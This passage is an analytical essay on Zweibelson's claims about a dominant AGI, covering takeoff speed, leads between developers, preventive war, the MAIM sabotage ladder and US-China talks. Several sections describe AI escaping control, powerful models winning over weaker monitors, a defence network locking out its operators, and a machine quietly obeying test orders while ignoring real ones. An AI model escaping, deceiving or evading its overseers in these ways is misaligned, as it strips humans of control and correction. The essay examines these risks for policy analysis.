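Zweibelson illustrates rapid improvement with an AI that can write a good doctoral dissertation in a month. Its owner could run 1,000 copies and feed their discoveries back into the system, which would produce a million dissertations in a week, then in a day and eventually in an hour.

Making copies is easier than turning new research into a better AI again and again without slowing down. Suppose a system's research ability doubles in the first year. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the next ones take six months, three months and so on. All the doublings would fit within two years, so ability would rise faster and faster until it reached some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 50 per cent longer than the last, the next three take 18, 27 and about 40 months, and progress gradually slows.

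AI already helps programmers build its successors, so some of this feedback exists. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on whether research ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Faster thinking also speeds up only part of research. If researchers spend half their time on ideas and code and the other half waiting for experiments to run, an AI that did the first half instantly would only double their pace.

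Zweibelson expects AGI to work on shortages of chips and electricity too. It might design a better chip in a day, but somebody would still have to build the factory. Better ideas could reduce the number of experiments researchers need, though. Very rapid improvement is still possible, but the need to build factories and run experiments makes a change over several years more plausible than one over several days. Several years would give rivals time to react.

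### Could one developer pull far ahead?

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast the technology is improving. If two developers follow the same path g months apart, and the ability of their systems doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(g/d)

If ability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is only about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Bostrom similarly argues that a project just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. According to Grace, he found that leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Today's top developers are close together, but the same gap in months could become a huge gap in ability if progress speeds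 up.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a section he contributed to Grace's summary, replies that new technologies usually spread because their owners make more money by selling them than by hiding them, and that a small group with a secret still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive, equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort, to outcompete everyone else. Leading AI companies have become much bigger since 2014. One that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same total, but its competitors would also be much bigger.

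One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it could defeat the armies or steal what it needed. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a government was more likely to seize a very successful AI company than the company was to seize things from governments.

However, conquerors can sometimes defeat larger opponents. In the same discussion, another reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others replied that the Spaniards also had many local allies and that European diseases had killed many of their opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, thought the allies strengthened the comparison. An AI could advise one side in a world war and be in charge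 when the war ended. This is more plausible than a laboratory defeating every army by itself, but the AI would need the trust of the people fighting.

A capable AI might also never become a single actor. Grace notes that copies of one model could together do more than all of humanity and still work for thousands of different owners. If two armies rented the same model, their copies would have the same abilities but receive opposing orders. The developer would have a decisive advantage only if it could keep the best version for itself or control the copies it had supplied to others.

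After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026, Palantir's technology chief said that replacing Claude had done no harm. If that is right, no single developer had a monopoly on the language model abilities that Maven needed. This is weaker evidence about the most advanced AI research, because summarising intelligence for an officer may not require the best model.

Publishing research makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of the others. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness would make a singleton less likely. If anyone could download a model that was six months behind the best secret one, no developer would be more than six months ahead of anybody with enough computers to run the free model. But a country with a tenth as many chips as another could run only about a tenth as many copies. The companies or governments that release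 such models could also stop just when the lead became most valuable.

Theft would have a similar effect, and Zweibelson considers it likely. In 2026 he warned that AI companies guard their work badly, and in one of his scenarios China reaches AGI within about a year of OpenAI, partly by stealing from American companies. He also worries that a lead of three to six months would be too short for the United States and its allies. But three months would be enough if the first AGI immediately gained an advantage that nobody could match.

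### Would the machine escape?

Zweibelson gives two reasons to expect a superintelligent machine to escape. Its designers are fallible, so their safeguards will contain mistakes it can exploit. He also thinks no intelligence can build a prison that will hold one greater than itself.

The second reason is too strong as a general rule, because some physical barriers work however intelligent the prisoner is. But a useful AI can't be completely isolated. A machine commander needs radio links, live data and the power to give orders, and each of these gives it a way to affect the outside world. Confining it securely enough might make it useless for command.

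Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* heavily influenced Zweibelson's 2026 article, suggests using less powerful but trusted models to monitor more powerful ones. Zweibelson replies that a powerful model, like a clever prisoner, might win over its guards or find an unforeseen way out. This is a real danger if the monitors share the powerful model's weaknesses, for instance because one company trained them all on the same data. A developer could reduce the danger by using different kinds of monitors and having some of them inspect only the model's actions and never communicate with it.

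The AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 did so without being superintelligent. The laboratories did find out, which is mildly reassuring, but any escapes that went unnoticed would not have been disclosed. These cases make it more believable that AI will sometimes break its limits, but they are weaker evidence that one system could do so everywhere and permanently.

An AI that stayed under human control could also help someone dominate the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* assumes that developers can make an AGI follow their instructions. Unless the first project to build one arranged otherwise, its governing board would have the final say over what the AGI did and over any systems the AGI later built. If those systems quickly became superintelligent, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others acted soon. So even if the AI never escaped control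 and made the decisions itself, a handful of people could make them through it.

### What Zweibelson thinks might happen next

In Zweibelson's most hopeful outcome, a singleton (a single dominant AI system) protects everyone. It settles disputes so well that nobody has a reason to fight, and war becomes obsolete. People would be safe and probably rich, but they would no longer be in charge. He suggests that they would also lose their free will, but that doesn't follow, because a person who can't start a war can still choose a job, a religion or a government.

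The machine might instead protect only one nation, if its makers succeeded in giving it that aim. The people of that nation could live much as in the first outcome, while everyone else lived under a power they had no part in choosing. If another country had a similar machine, the two systems might fight until one won, with no people making the decisions on either side.

In the worst outcomes, the dominant AI system enslaves people, uses them as soldiers, or wipes them out to take the resources they depend on. People might also destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons while trying to stop it.

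In Zweibelson's strangest outcome, people believe they are free while the machine manages their lives, like zoo animals that can't see the bars. Governments might think they still controlled their weapons when they no longer did. Bostrom's nearly undetectable singleton would look similar to the people living under it, but he offers it as an example of how lightly a machine could govern.

A perfect version of this zoo is a poor basis for policy because no observation could rule it out. Its inhabitants would see exactly what free people see. A cruder version is easier to investigate. Officers could order harmless truck movements that the system had advised against, then send someone to check whether the trucks had really moved. A very clever machine might carry out the test orders and ignore the important ones, but an ordinary system that had quietly taken over more decisions than it should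 have would probably fail the test.

### Is it really a paradox?

Zweibelson uses "paradox" mostly to mean that people would build something whose behaviour they couldn't foresee. He compares its arrival to an event horizon, beyond which we can't see what happens. The system might keep the goals its makers gave it or replace them with others they couldn't understand.

This is frightening, but it isn't a paradox in the usual philosophical sense of a contradiction that follows from assumptions that all seem true. People often make things they can't predict. The programmers of a strong chess program can't predict its next move, and parents can't predict what their children will believe at forty. Zweibelson comes closer to a paradox when he describes a tool that adopts purposes of its own, since a state could lose control by succeeding in its attempt to gain more. Even that is better described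 as a trade-off, because the more a machine can do without its makers, the more useful it is to them and the harder it is to restrain.

A bigger problem is that Zweibelson predicts a lot about a machine he calls unpredictable. He says the reasoning behind its choices probably couldn't fit into game theory, the mathematics of how rational opponents respond to each other. Yet he expects the first superintelligence to stop any rival from emerging. In 2026 he writes more bluntly that an AGI from a laboratory in Berkeley would try to eliminate one about to appear in Beijing "at all costs".

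He could defend this by comparison with the chess program. We can't predict its moves, but we can predict that it will beat us, because we know its goal. Similarly, a machine with almost any goal might try to prevent rivals, since a rival could interfere with that goal, whether it was curing diseases or covering the Earth in solar panels.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of strategic reasoning that Zweibelson says may not apply to a superintelligence. It also doesn't show that a machine would eliminate its rival. The machine could make a deal with its rival, merge with it, or persuade the other country to give up the project, which Zweibelson had listed as a possibility in 2023. Fighting a near-equal is risky, and two machines that could inspect each other's code might find it easier than governments do to trust an agreement, though they might also find it easier to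 deceive each other.

Zweibelson's own scenarios don't follow the prediction. In the first, the American AGI arrives in 2026 and the Chinese one in 2027, and both exist until 2030. They fight only after the American system takes full control of national defence and the Chinese system concludes that an attack is almost certain. Zweibelson calls the invisible conflict that follows a "phantasmal war". In the second scenario, several companies are close to superintelligence at about the same time. These scenarios are plausible partly because whoever comes first doesn't win immediately.

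The uncertainty also matters for his advice that democracies should win the race to AGI. Winning achieves very little if the machine's conduct does not depend on who builds it. If a democratic government can make the machine more likely to protect people, then the machine's conduct is at least partly predictable, and research into how to influence it is more important than finishing a few months early.

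### Giving up decisions one at a time

People can hand over decisions to a machine that is no cleverer than they are. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson describes how they might move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and eventually fall off it because they can't keep up. His examples include a defence system that shoots down rockets automatically but leaves a person to decide about something as large as an aircraft. An army could later let the system decide about drones as well, then about aircraft that didn't answer the radio. Each change might be sensible after a near miss, and none would require a more intelligent machine.

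This could happen without anyone intending it, just as small delegations could turn a shared platform into a machine commander. It depends on habit, competition and the cost of staff rather than a sudden breakthrough, so it is much easier to imagine in the next ten years than Zweibelson's five steps. It is also easier to reverse, provided the government still has people who can do the work.

One scenario in the 2026 article combines delegation with an escape. The leaders of 27 nations promise that only people will make major decisions about a new AI defence network. A week later, the network locks out its operators. By then the governments have connected their weapons and sensors to it, so the network needs far less power to take over than if it had to build its own army. This is a good reason to be careful about what an AI system can access, even if superintelligence is a long way off.

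One government can create a machine commander by delegating its military decisions, but a singleton would be much harder to arrange because every powerful state would have to give way to the same authority. NATO and Poland have bought versions of Maven, and more American allies may do the same, but China has no reason to run its forces on American software. Shared purchases will probably produce a bloc with similar systems, facing another bloc with different ones.

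States have already failed to hand over a less powerful technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected other countries to outvote it in the United Nations, as one reader recalled in the discussion of Grace's summary. A proposal for a world AI would raise a stronger form of the same objection, since whoever wrote the machine's goals would affect every decision it made. Governments would also want proof that nobody had built in a secret loyalty, and testers may be unable to provide it.

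Bostrom also mentions that if all advanced societies came to share the same basic values, a singleton could arise without conquest or a treaty. Having similar models advise every government would not be enough to create one, even if the governments came to want the same things. Two copies of a model might each advise their own government to seize the same island, for the same reasons. The copies would form a singleton only if they worked towards one goal for both countries.

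Fear could make governments more willing to agree, particularly after a war that almost destroyed them. They might then set up an authority with the power to prevent weapons of mass destruction and little else. It could use ordinary AI for surveillance and inspections while elected officials made the final decisions. The authority would meet Bostrom's definition if no state could defy it and it could also control matters such as territory and taxation, even though a machine would make few of its important decisions.

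Bostrom warns that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other technologies let it defeat every challenge. A government asked to join one would therefore need to be confident that the singleton's goals would remain acceptable for centuries. Without that confidence, it would probably keep its own forces and have good reason to watch what its rivals were building.

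## Would states go to war to stop a rival's dominant AI?

If a government believed that a rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless, it might attack while it still had a chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be much weaker later. A machine commander, or a very capable AI that people still controlled, could cause the same fear without being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, if it seemed likely to give one country power that no other could resist.

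Governments have considered preventive attacks before and sometimes carried them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A war to stop American or Chinese AI would be far more dangerous for the attacker, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

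### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail, and one of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to leave its neighbour alone, but it may have little reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war for this reason even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

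AI could make such promises especially hard to believe. Countries keep their word partly because breaking it has consequences, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a country with dominant AI might barely feel consequences that would deter it today. Its voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might never get a chance to retaliate. Even a president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or find dominance more tempting once it is within reach.

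The stronger state could try to compensate its neighbour in advance, for instance by handing over an island. But it could take the island back later.

### When attacking looks worthwhile

Suppose two states divide something worth 1, and each holds 0.5. If one of them gains a dominant AI, the other expects to keep only 0.05. If the threatened state attacks now, it expects to stop the AI and hold on to its half, but to pay 0.2 in costs, which leaves it with 0.3. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the rival will become dominant if it does nothing. Waiting is then worth

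0.5(1 − q) + 0.05q = 0.5 − 0.45q

and attacking is better if

0.3 > 0.5 − 0.45q, or q > 0.2 / 0.45 ≈ 44%

If the rival has a 30 per cent chance of dominance, waiting is worth 0.365 to the state and it does not attack. At 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.23 and the state attacks. If the costs of war rise to 0.5, attacking is worth nothing, so the state never attacks, even if the rival is certain to dominate.

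Both states would prefer a peaceful deal in which the threatened state kept a share of 0.35. The rival would get 0.65, more than it could expect after a war. But once the rival was dominant, it could leave the threatened state with only 0.05, and the threatened state knows this when it decides whether to fight.

Nuclear weapons make attacking much less attractive. Suppose the threatened state values a nuclear war at −1, because it would lose far more than what is in dispute. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation lowers the value of attacking from 0.3 to 0.17 and raises the threshold from 44 to about 73 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, attacking is worth 0.04, which is less than the state would keep under its rival's dominance, so it doesn't attack.

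An attack may also fail. If it has a probability w of stopping the rival's AI, and otherwise leaves the chance of dominance unchanged, the threshold becomes

q > 0.2 / (0.45w)

With an even chance of success, the state should attack only if it thinks dominance is more than 89 per cent likely. If the chance of success is below about 44 per cent, it should never attack.

Doubts about a rival's AI can also make the danger seem smaller. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries might not be sure of: whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. An adversary that gave these probabilities of 50, 60 and 50 per cent, each assuming the ones before, would estimate the overall danger at 15 per cent, far below the threshold. It might also expect to catch up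 later, and so have less to lose by waiting.

### Zweibelson's nuclear first strike

In 2026 Zweibelson wrote that AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike "for some societies and groups". His main reason is that a state can't catch up once its rival has won the race, and the winner may be vulnerable only briefly, before it can use its AGI. A nuclear-armed government that was losing might therefore launch what he calls a spoiling attack. He also expects some people to rebel against machine rule, before or after it arrives. Unlike a nuclear bomb, an AGI could turn on its makers, so a government might fear a rival's AGI even if it trusted the rival.

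In the worked case, Zweibelson assumes that q is close to 100 per cent, that the attack would work and that retaliation would be bearable. All three assumptions are doubtful. The attacker would need to know when the rival was about to succeed. It might start a nuclear war over a project that was going to fail anyway if it struck too early, or strike after copies of the model were already running elsewhere. The rival's nuclear forces would also still be working, because the attack would come before the AGI had changed anything.

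A state would not need nuclear weapons to destroy a rival's data centre. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, which can carry conventional explosives. Zweibelson's reasoning therefore supports a preventive attack of some kind better than it supports a nuclear one. The reasoning is most worrying when applied to a government that has few non-nuclear weapons able to reach its rival, or whose leaders think they will die if they lose.

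In 2023 Zweibelson warned of a catastrophic war between those with a working singleton and those still trying to develop one. Countries without a singleton would have a strong reason to form an alliance. If two of them split the costs in the worked case, each would bear 0.1 and the threshold would fall to 22 per cent. But each would be better off if the other attacked alone. The leading country could also break up the alliance by offering some members protection or a share of its new medicines and wealth, though they would have to trust promises that the commitment problem makes doubtful.

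### Could AI find the submarines?

In the worked case, the threatened state loses almost everything only if its own nuclear weapons no longer protect it. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or locate every mobile missile launcher on land. It might also design a missile defence to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

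Fearon thinks this is unlikely. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence. He argues that a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand.

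Suppose a country has 50 submarines and launchers, and an attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent each, at least one has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The chances might not be independent, though, because a new way of detecting submarines could expose all of them at once, or one error in the attacker's software could spare every target.

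The defender can also respond. Fearon suggests adding decoys, which may themselves use AI, or moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow. A general can also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, which no computer can predict. To guard against cyberattacks, a government could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper.

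A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Even if the defence worked, an enemy could smuggle a small bomb into a port or send one in an underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that bypasses missile defences, apparently in part because the United States is working on such defences.

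Fearon's argument is strong for the United States and Russia, which have large and varied arsenals, but weaker for a country with a few dozen missiles. The argument also depends on timing, because a country can build decoys quickly but needs many years to build a submarine, and a rival with much better AI might attack in the meantime. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the officers who control the weapons. He replies that we can't plan for anything if we imagine any power that the laws of physics permit. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

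If nuclear forces survive, they reduce the incentive for preventive war by making an attack more dangerous now and protecting the weaker state later. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. In the worked case, a state that could still defend its vital interests might keep 0.3 under a rival's dominance instead of 0.05. It would then gain nothing by attacking, since a war would also leave it with 0.3.

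A dominant AI could still be very useful against a nuclear-armed country. Fearon expects that better targeting could help an army take disputed territory that the other side doesn't value enough to risk nuclear war. He also thinks that even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could make a crisis more dangerous, because each side would worry that the other would strike first. He considers a planned surprise attack less likely.

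### What leaders believe

A leader who has never heard these arguments might still order an attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, argues that decisions about war depend more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. For example, Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go program as a sign of American state power, even though a private company had built it.

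According to another RAND study, leaders considering an attack would first have to believe that a rival's AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies "committed to their destruction". They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway. In that case, they "might roll the iron dice", according to the passage Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. These are the same conditions as in the worked case, and a leader would have to accept all of them at once.

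Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think preventive war over AGI most likely, and Zachary Burdette of RAND and his co-authors among those who think it least likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. Mueller also notes that an attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its lead. Such a state might expect lower costs from war. If those costs were 0.1 instead of 0.2, and it had as much to lose, its threshold would be 22 per cent. Restraining the winner of the race may therefore be as important as reassuring the loser.

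Mueller adds that China may not want to attack American AI projects. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to use faster. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make an attack more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Openness would help in either case, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets, so a fast race might well be secretive too. Leaders would then have just as much doubt and less time to resolve it.

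### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state would lose much less by sabotaging a rival's AI than by going to war, so sabotage can look worthwhile even when the AI is much less likely to become dominant. Suppose a state would lose 0.01 by launching a cyberattack that has a one-in-five chance of stopping the rival's AI. By the same reasoning as in the worked case, the attack is worthwhile if the chance of dominance is above 0.01 / (0.45 × 0.2), or about 11 per cent.

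Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a theory of deterrence based on the ease of sabotaging AI projects. The name comes from the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds, since they would have reason to do so whether its makers lost control of the AI or used it as a weapon. That expectation should deter governments from trying.

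The theory includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage, such as reading developers' messages. The next step is covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to tamper with the training data or making chips fail more often. Training results are hard to predict, so the developers might blame a poor result on bad luck. The ladder then moves to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes on data centres and power plants. The most severe step is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

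They also set conditions for keeping this arrangement stable. Both sides need to know the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. Data centres should be far from cities. Inspectors should be able to tell a project meant to achieve dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, perhaps using an AI that examines the code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. Governments should keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and terrorists. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each would stay vulnerable.

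The last condition is hard to accept, because governments would have to leave their most valuable technology exposed to their main rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this level of security isn't realistic. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still betray it. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and forcing them out would weaken the companies. These are good reasons to expect the projects to stay vulnerable for some years, but governments may still try to secure them.

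Governments practising MAIM would also find it difficult to know when to act. Nuclear retaliation follows an explosion that everyone can see, but they would have to judge when a rival's training run had become too dangerous. Inspections would help, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but rivals that trusted each other enough to allow them would have less need for threats.

Secret sabotage is also a poor warning. A developer that puts a failed training run down to bad luck will try again, and one whose run failed by accident may blame a rival. Most sabotage only causes delay, so the saboteur would have to repeat it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but didn't end its enrichment programme. If each attack had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to war, ten attacks would together have about a 40 per cent chance.

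Attacks on data centres can also happen in wars that have little to do with AI. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In a war over Taiwan, an American or Chinese government that lost a data centre might not know whether its enemy wanted to win the battle or to cripple its AI permanently.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of how great powers will behave anyway. They argue that a voluntary pause would fail without verification or the threat of force, and that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke China. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better inspections. The theory is convincing as a prediction that governments will spy on and sometimes sabotage each other's AI projects, but there is much less reason to believe that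 this will produce a stable peace.

Other strategies rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. RAND has published a strategy called "AGI Rideout", which would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and would prepare defences against any weapons a rival's AI produced. If leaders expected to survive a rival's breakthrough, they would have less reason to use force to prevent it.

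### Making restraint believable

Even an imperfect promise of restraint can prevent a war. If the promise convinced the threatened state that it would keep 0.2 under its rival's dominance instead of 0.05, the threshold for attacking would rise from 44 to 67 per cent. Patell and Guest think such a promise would be very hard to make believable if everyone were certain that the United States was about to become dominant, but easier if there were a realistic level of doubt about this.

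They consider ways to go beyond what the United States says now and limit what it could do later. For instance, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules they train their models to follow, or build hardware that keeps an AI from having certain abilities. China would still need to check that the military version of a model followed the published rules, and the Pentagon would be very reluctant to allow that.

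Checking how countries use their computing power may be more practical. Brundage points out that a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so if a country could account for the use of most of its advanced chips, it would have little capacity left for a large secret project. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about traditional arms control, because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. But a model trained for civilian research could still give a country the lead that its rivals feared.

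Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to artificial general intelligence as a series of games and finds that risks that threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation. The United States and China have so far concentrated on risks of this kind.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

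Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and set the next talks for November. The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and its spokesman kept calling the talks an AI dialogue.

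InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

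VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the current relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

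On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, which they were still setting up. He expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen around 18 and 19 November, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

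If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese data centre by accident, Beijing might take it for sabotage. A quick call over the channel to explain the accident could prevent that dangerous mistake, but a real saboteur could make the same call, so China would want evidence such as the agent's records. Shared testing methods might also give each side a better idea of what the other's models can do, which would calm a government that had overestimated its rival but alarm one that had underestimated it.

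Neither measure solves the commitment problem, because neither gives China or the United States a reason to believe that the other, once dominant, would leave it alone. Inspections of the largest data centres would do more, because they could warn each government before its rival got too far ahead. But a country that hopes to win the race has little reason to agree to inspections until it fears it might lose.

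## Would a dominant AI change the nature of war?

A war to stop a rival's AI would have a new cause, but it would still be one government using force to protect itself from another. Zweibelson makes the bolder claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine could change what war is, or end it. Judging that claim requires an account of what war is. Most Western military theorists take theirs from Clausewitz, a Prussian veteran of the wars against Napoleon, whose widow published his unfinished book *On War* in 1832.

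### Violence, policy and a living opponent

*Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Compagnoni, 2023) quotes Clausewitz's definition of war as "an act of violence to force an opponent to fulfil our will". Violence is the means to a political purpose, such as winning a province, and destroying the enemy's army is worthwhile only if it helps achieve that purpose. Once the losses from fighting outweigh the value of the province, the government should make peace.

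The opponent also has a will. *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* quotes Clausewitz's description of war as "always the collision of two living forces". If each side answers violence with more violence, nothing in theory limits the escalation, though political aims usually limit it in practice.

Clausewitz also describes war as a "wondrous trinity" of passion, chance and reason. He links passion mainly with the people, who must hate the enemy enough to fight. He links chance mainly with the commander and the army, who must deal with luck and missing information. Rain delays one battalion, fog hides the enemy from another, and such accidents add up to what he calls friction. Reason belongs mainly to the government, which decides what the war is for.

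Clausewitz rejected the idea of "war by algebra", in which two states compare their strengths and settle their dispute without fighting, because he thought human passions made it impossible.

### Why new weapons don't settle the matter

*Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* (Mewett, 2014) gives the usual reading of Clausewitz, that war's character changes but its nature doesn't. Muskets, tanks and aircraft changed how people fought, but wars were still violent struggles over political aims. Defenders of this view expect the same of wars with AI.

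Their view combines a definition with a prediction. By definition, war requires violence and an opponent, and no invention could refute that. They also predict that people will keep having conflicts that fit the definition. The definition doesn't support this prediction, which could be false if, for instance, a world government disarmed everyone.

Some defenders therefore base their argument on the limits of AI. Baptiste Alloui-Cros, whose article Compagnoni answers, wrote that AI is a tool that speeds things up but can't make complex decisions, and that people will always be able to choose the course of a war. Zweibelson questions whether people will keep that choice.

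Shaheer Ahmad similarly argued in April 2026 on The Forge, an Australian defence department website, that war is a duel between political wills in which small events can have large, unforeseen effects. His example is the recent crisis between India and Pakistan, in which both sides departed from their established rules of engagement and, he says, fired surface-to-surface missiles and attack drones at each other's military sites for the first time. This is a good reason to expect that chance will still matter in wars with AI, but a weaker reason to think that people must stay in command, since human experts couldn't reliably predict such a crisis either.

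Clausewitz himself may not have thought that war's nature was constant. In *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, Echevarria (2017) cites documents drafted in 1812 and 1813 in which Clausewitz declared that the nature of war had changed. The French Revolution had turned the limited wars of kings into struggles between whole peoples, with more hatred and far larger stakes. In *On War*, Clausewitz also called the nature of war "composite" and variable.

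Clausewitz's account of history was questionable. He dismissed the wars of the eighteenth century as half-hearted, yet Frederick the Great counted some 853,000 battle deaths in the Seven Years' War. Modern theorists also need not agree with him. But if bringing ordinary citizens into war could change its nature, removing people from it might too.

### Does a machine on the staff count as a new actor?

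Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that human-machine teams are already changing the nature of war. He says that passion, creativity and political purpose are exclusively human, and that a human-machine team is a "truly new" actor because it thinks with a mixture of human and artificial intelligence.

Layton expects the character of war to change as a result, with software steering staffs towards attrition. Positional warfare tries to destroy men and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them, and these losses are much easier to count than the surprise and panic that manoeuvre warfare tries to cause among enemy commanders. He suggests that Ukraine's DELTA system may have contributed to the shift to positional fighting there in 2023, but admits that this is "unprovable". Minefields, drones and ammunition shortages could explain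 the shift without it.

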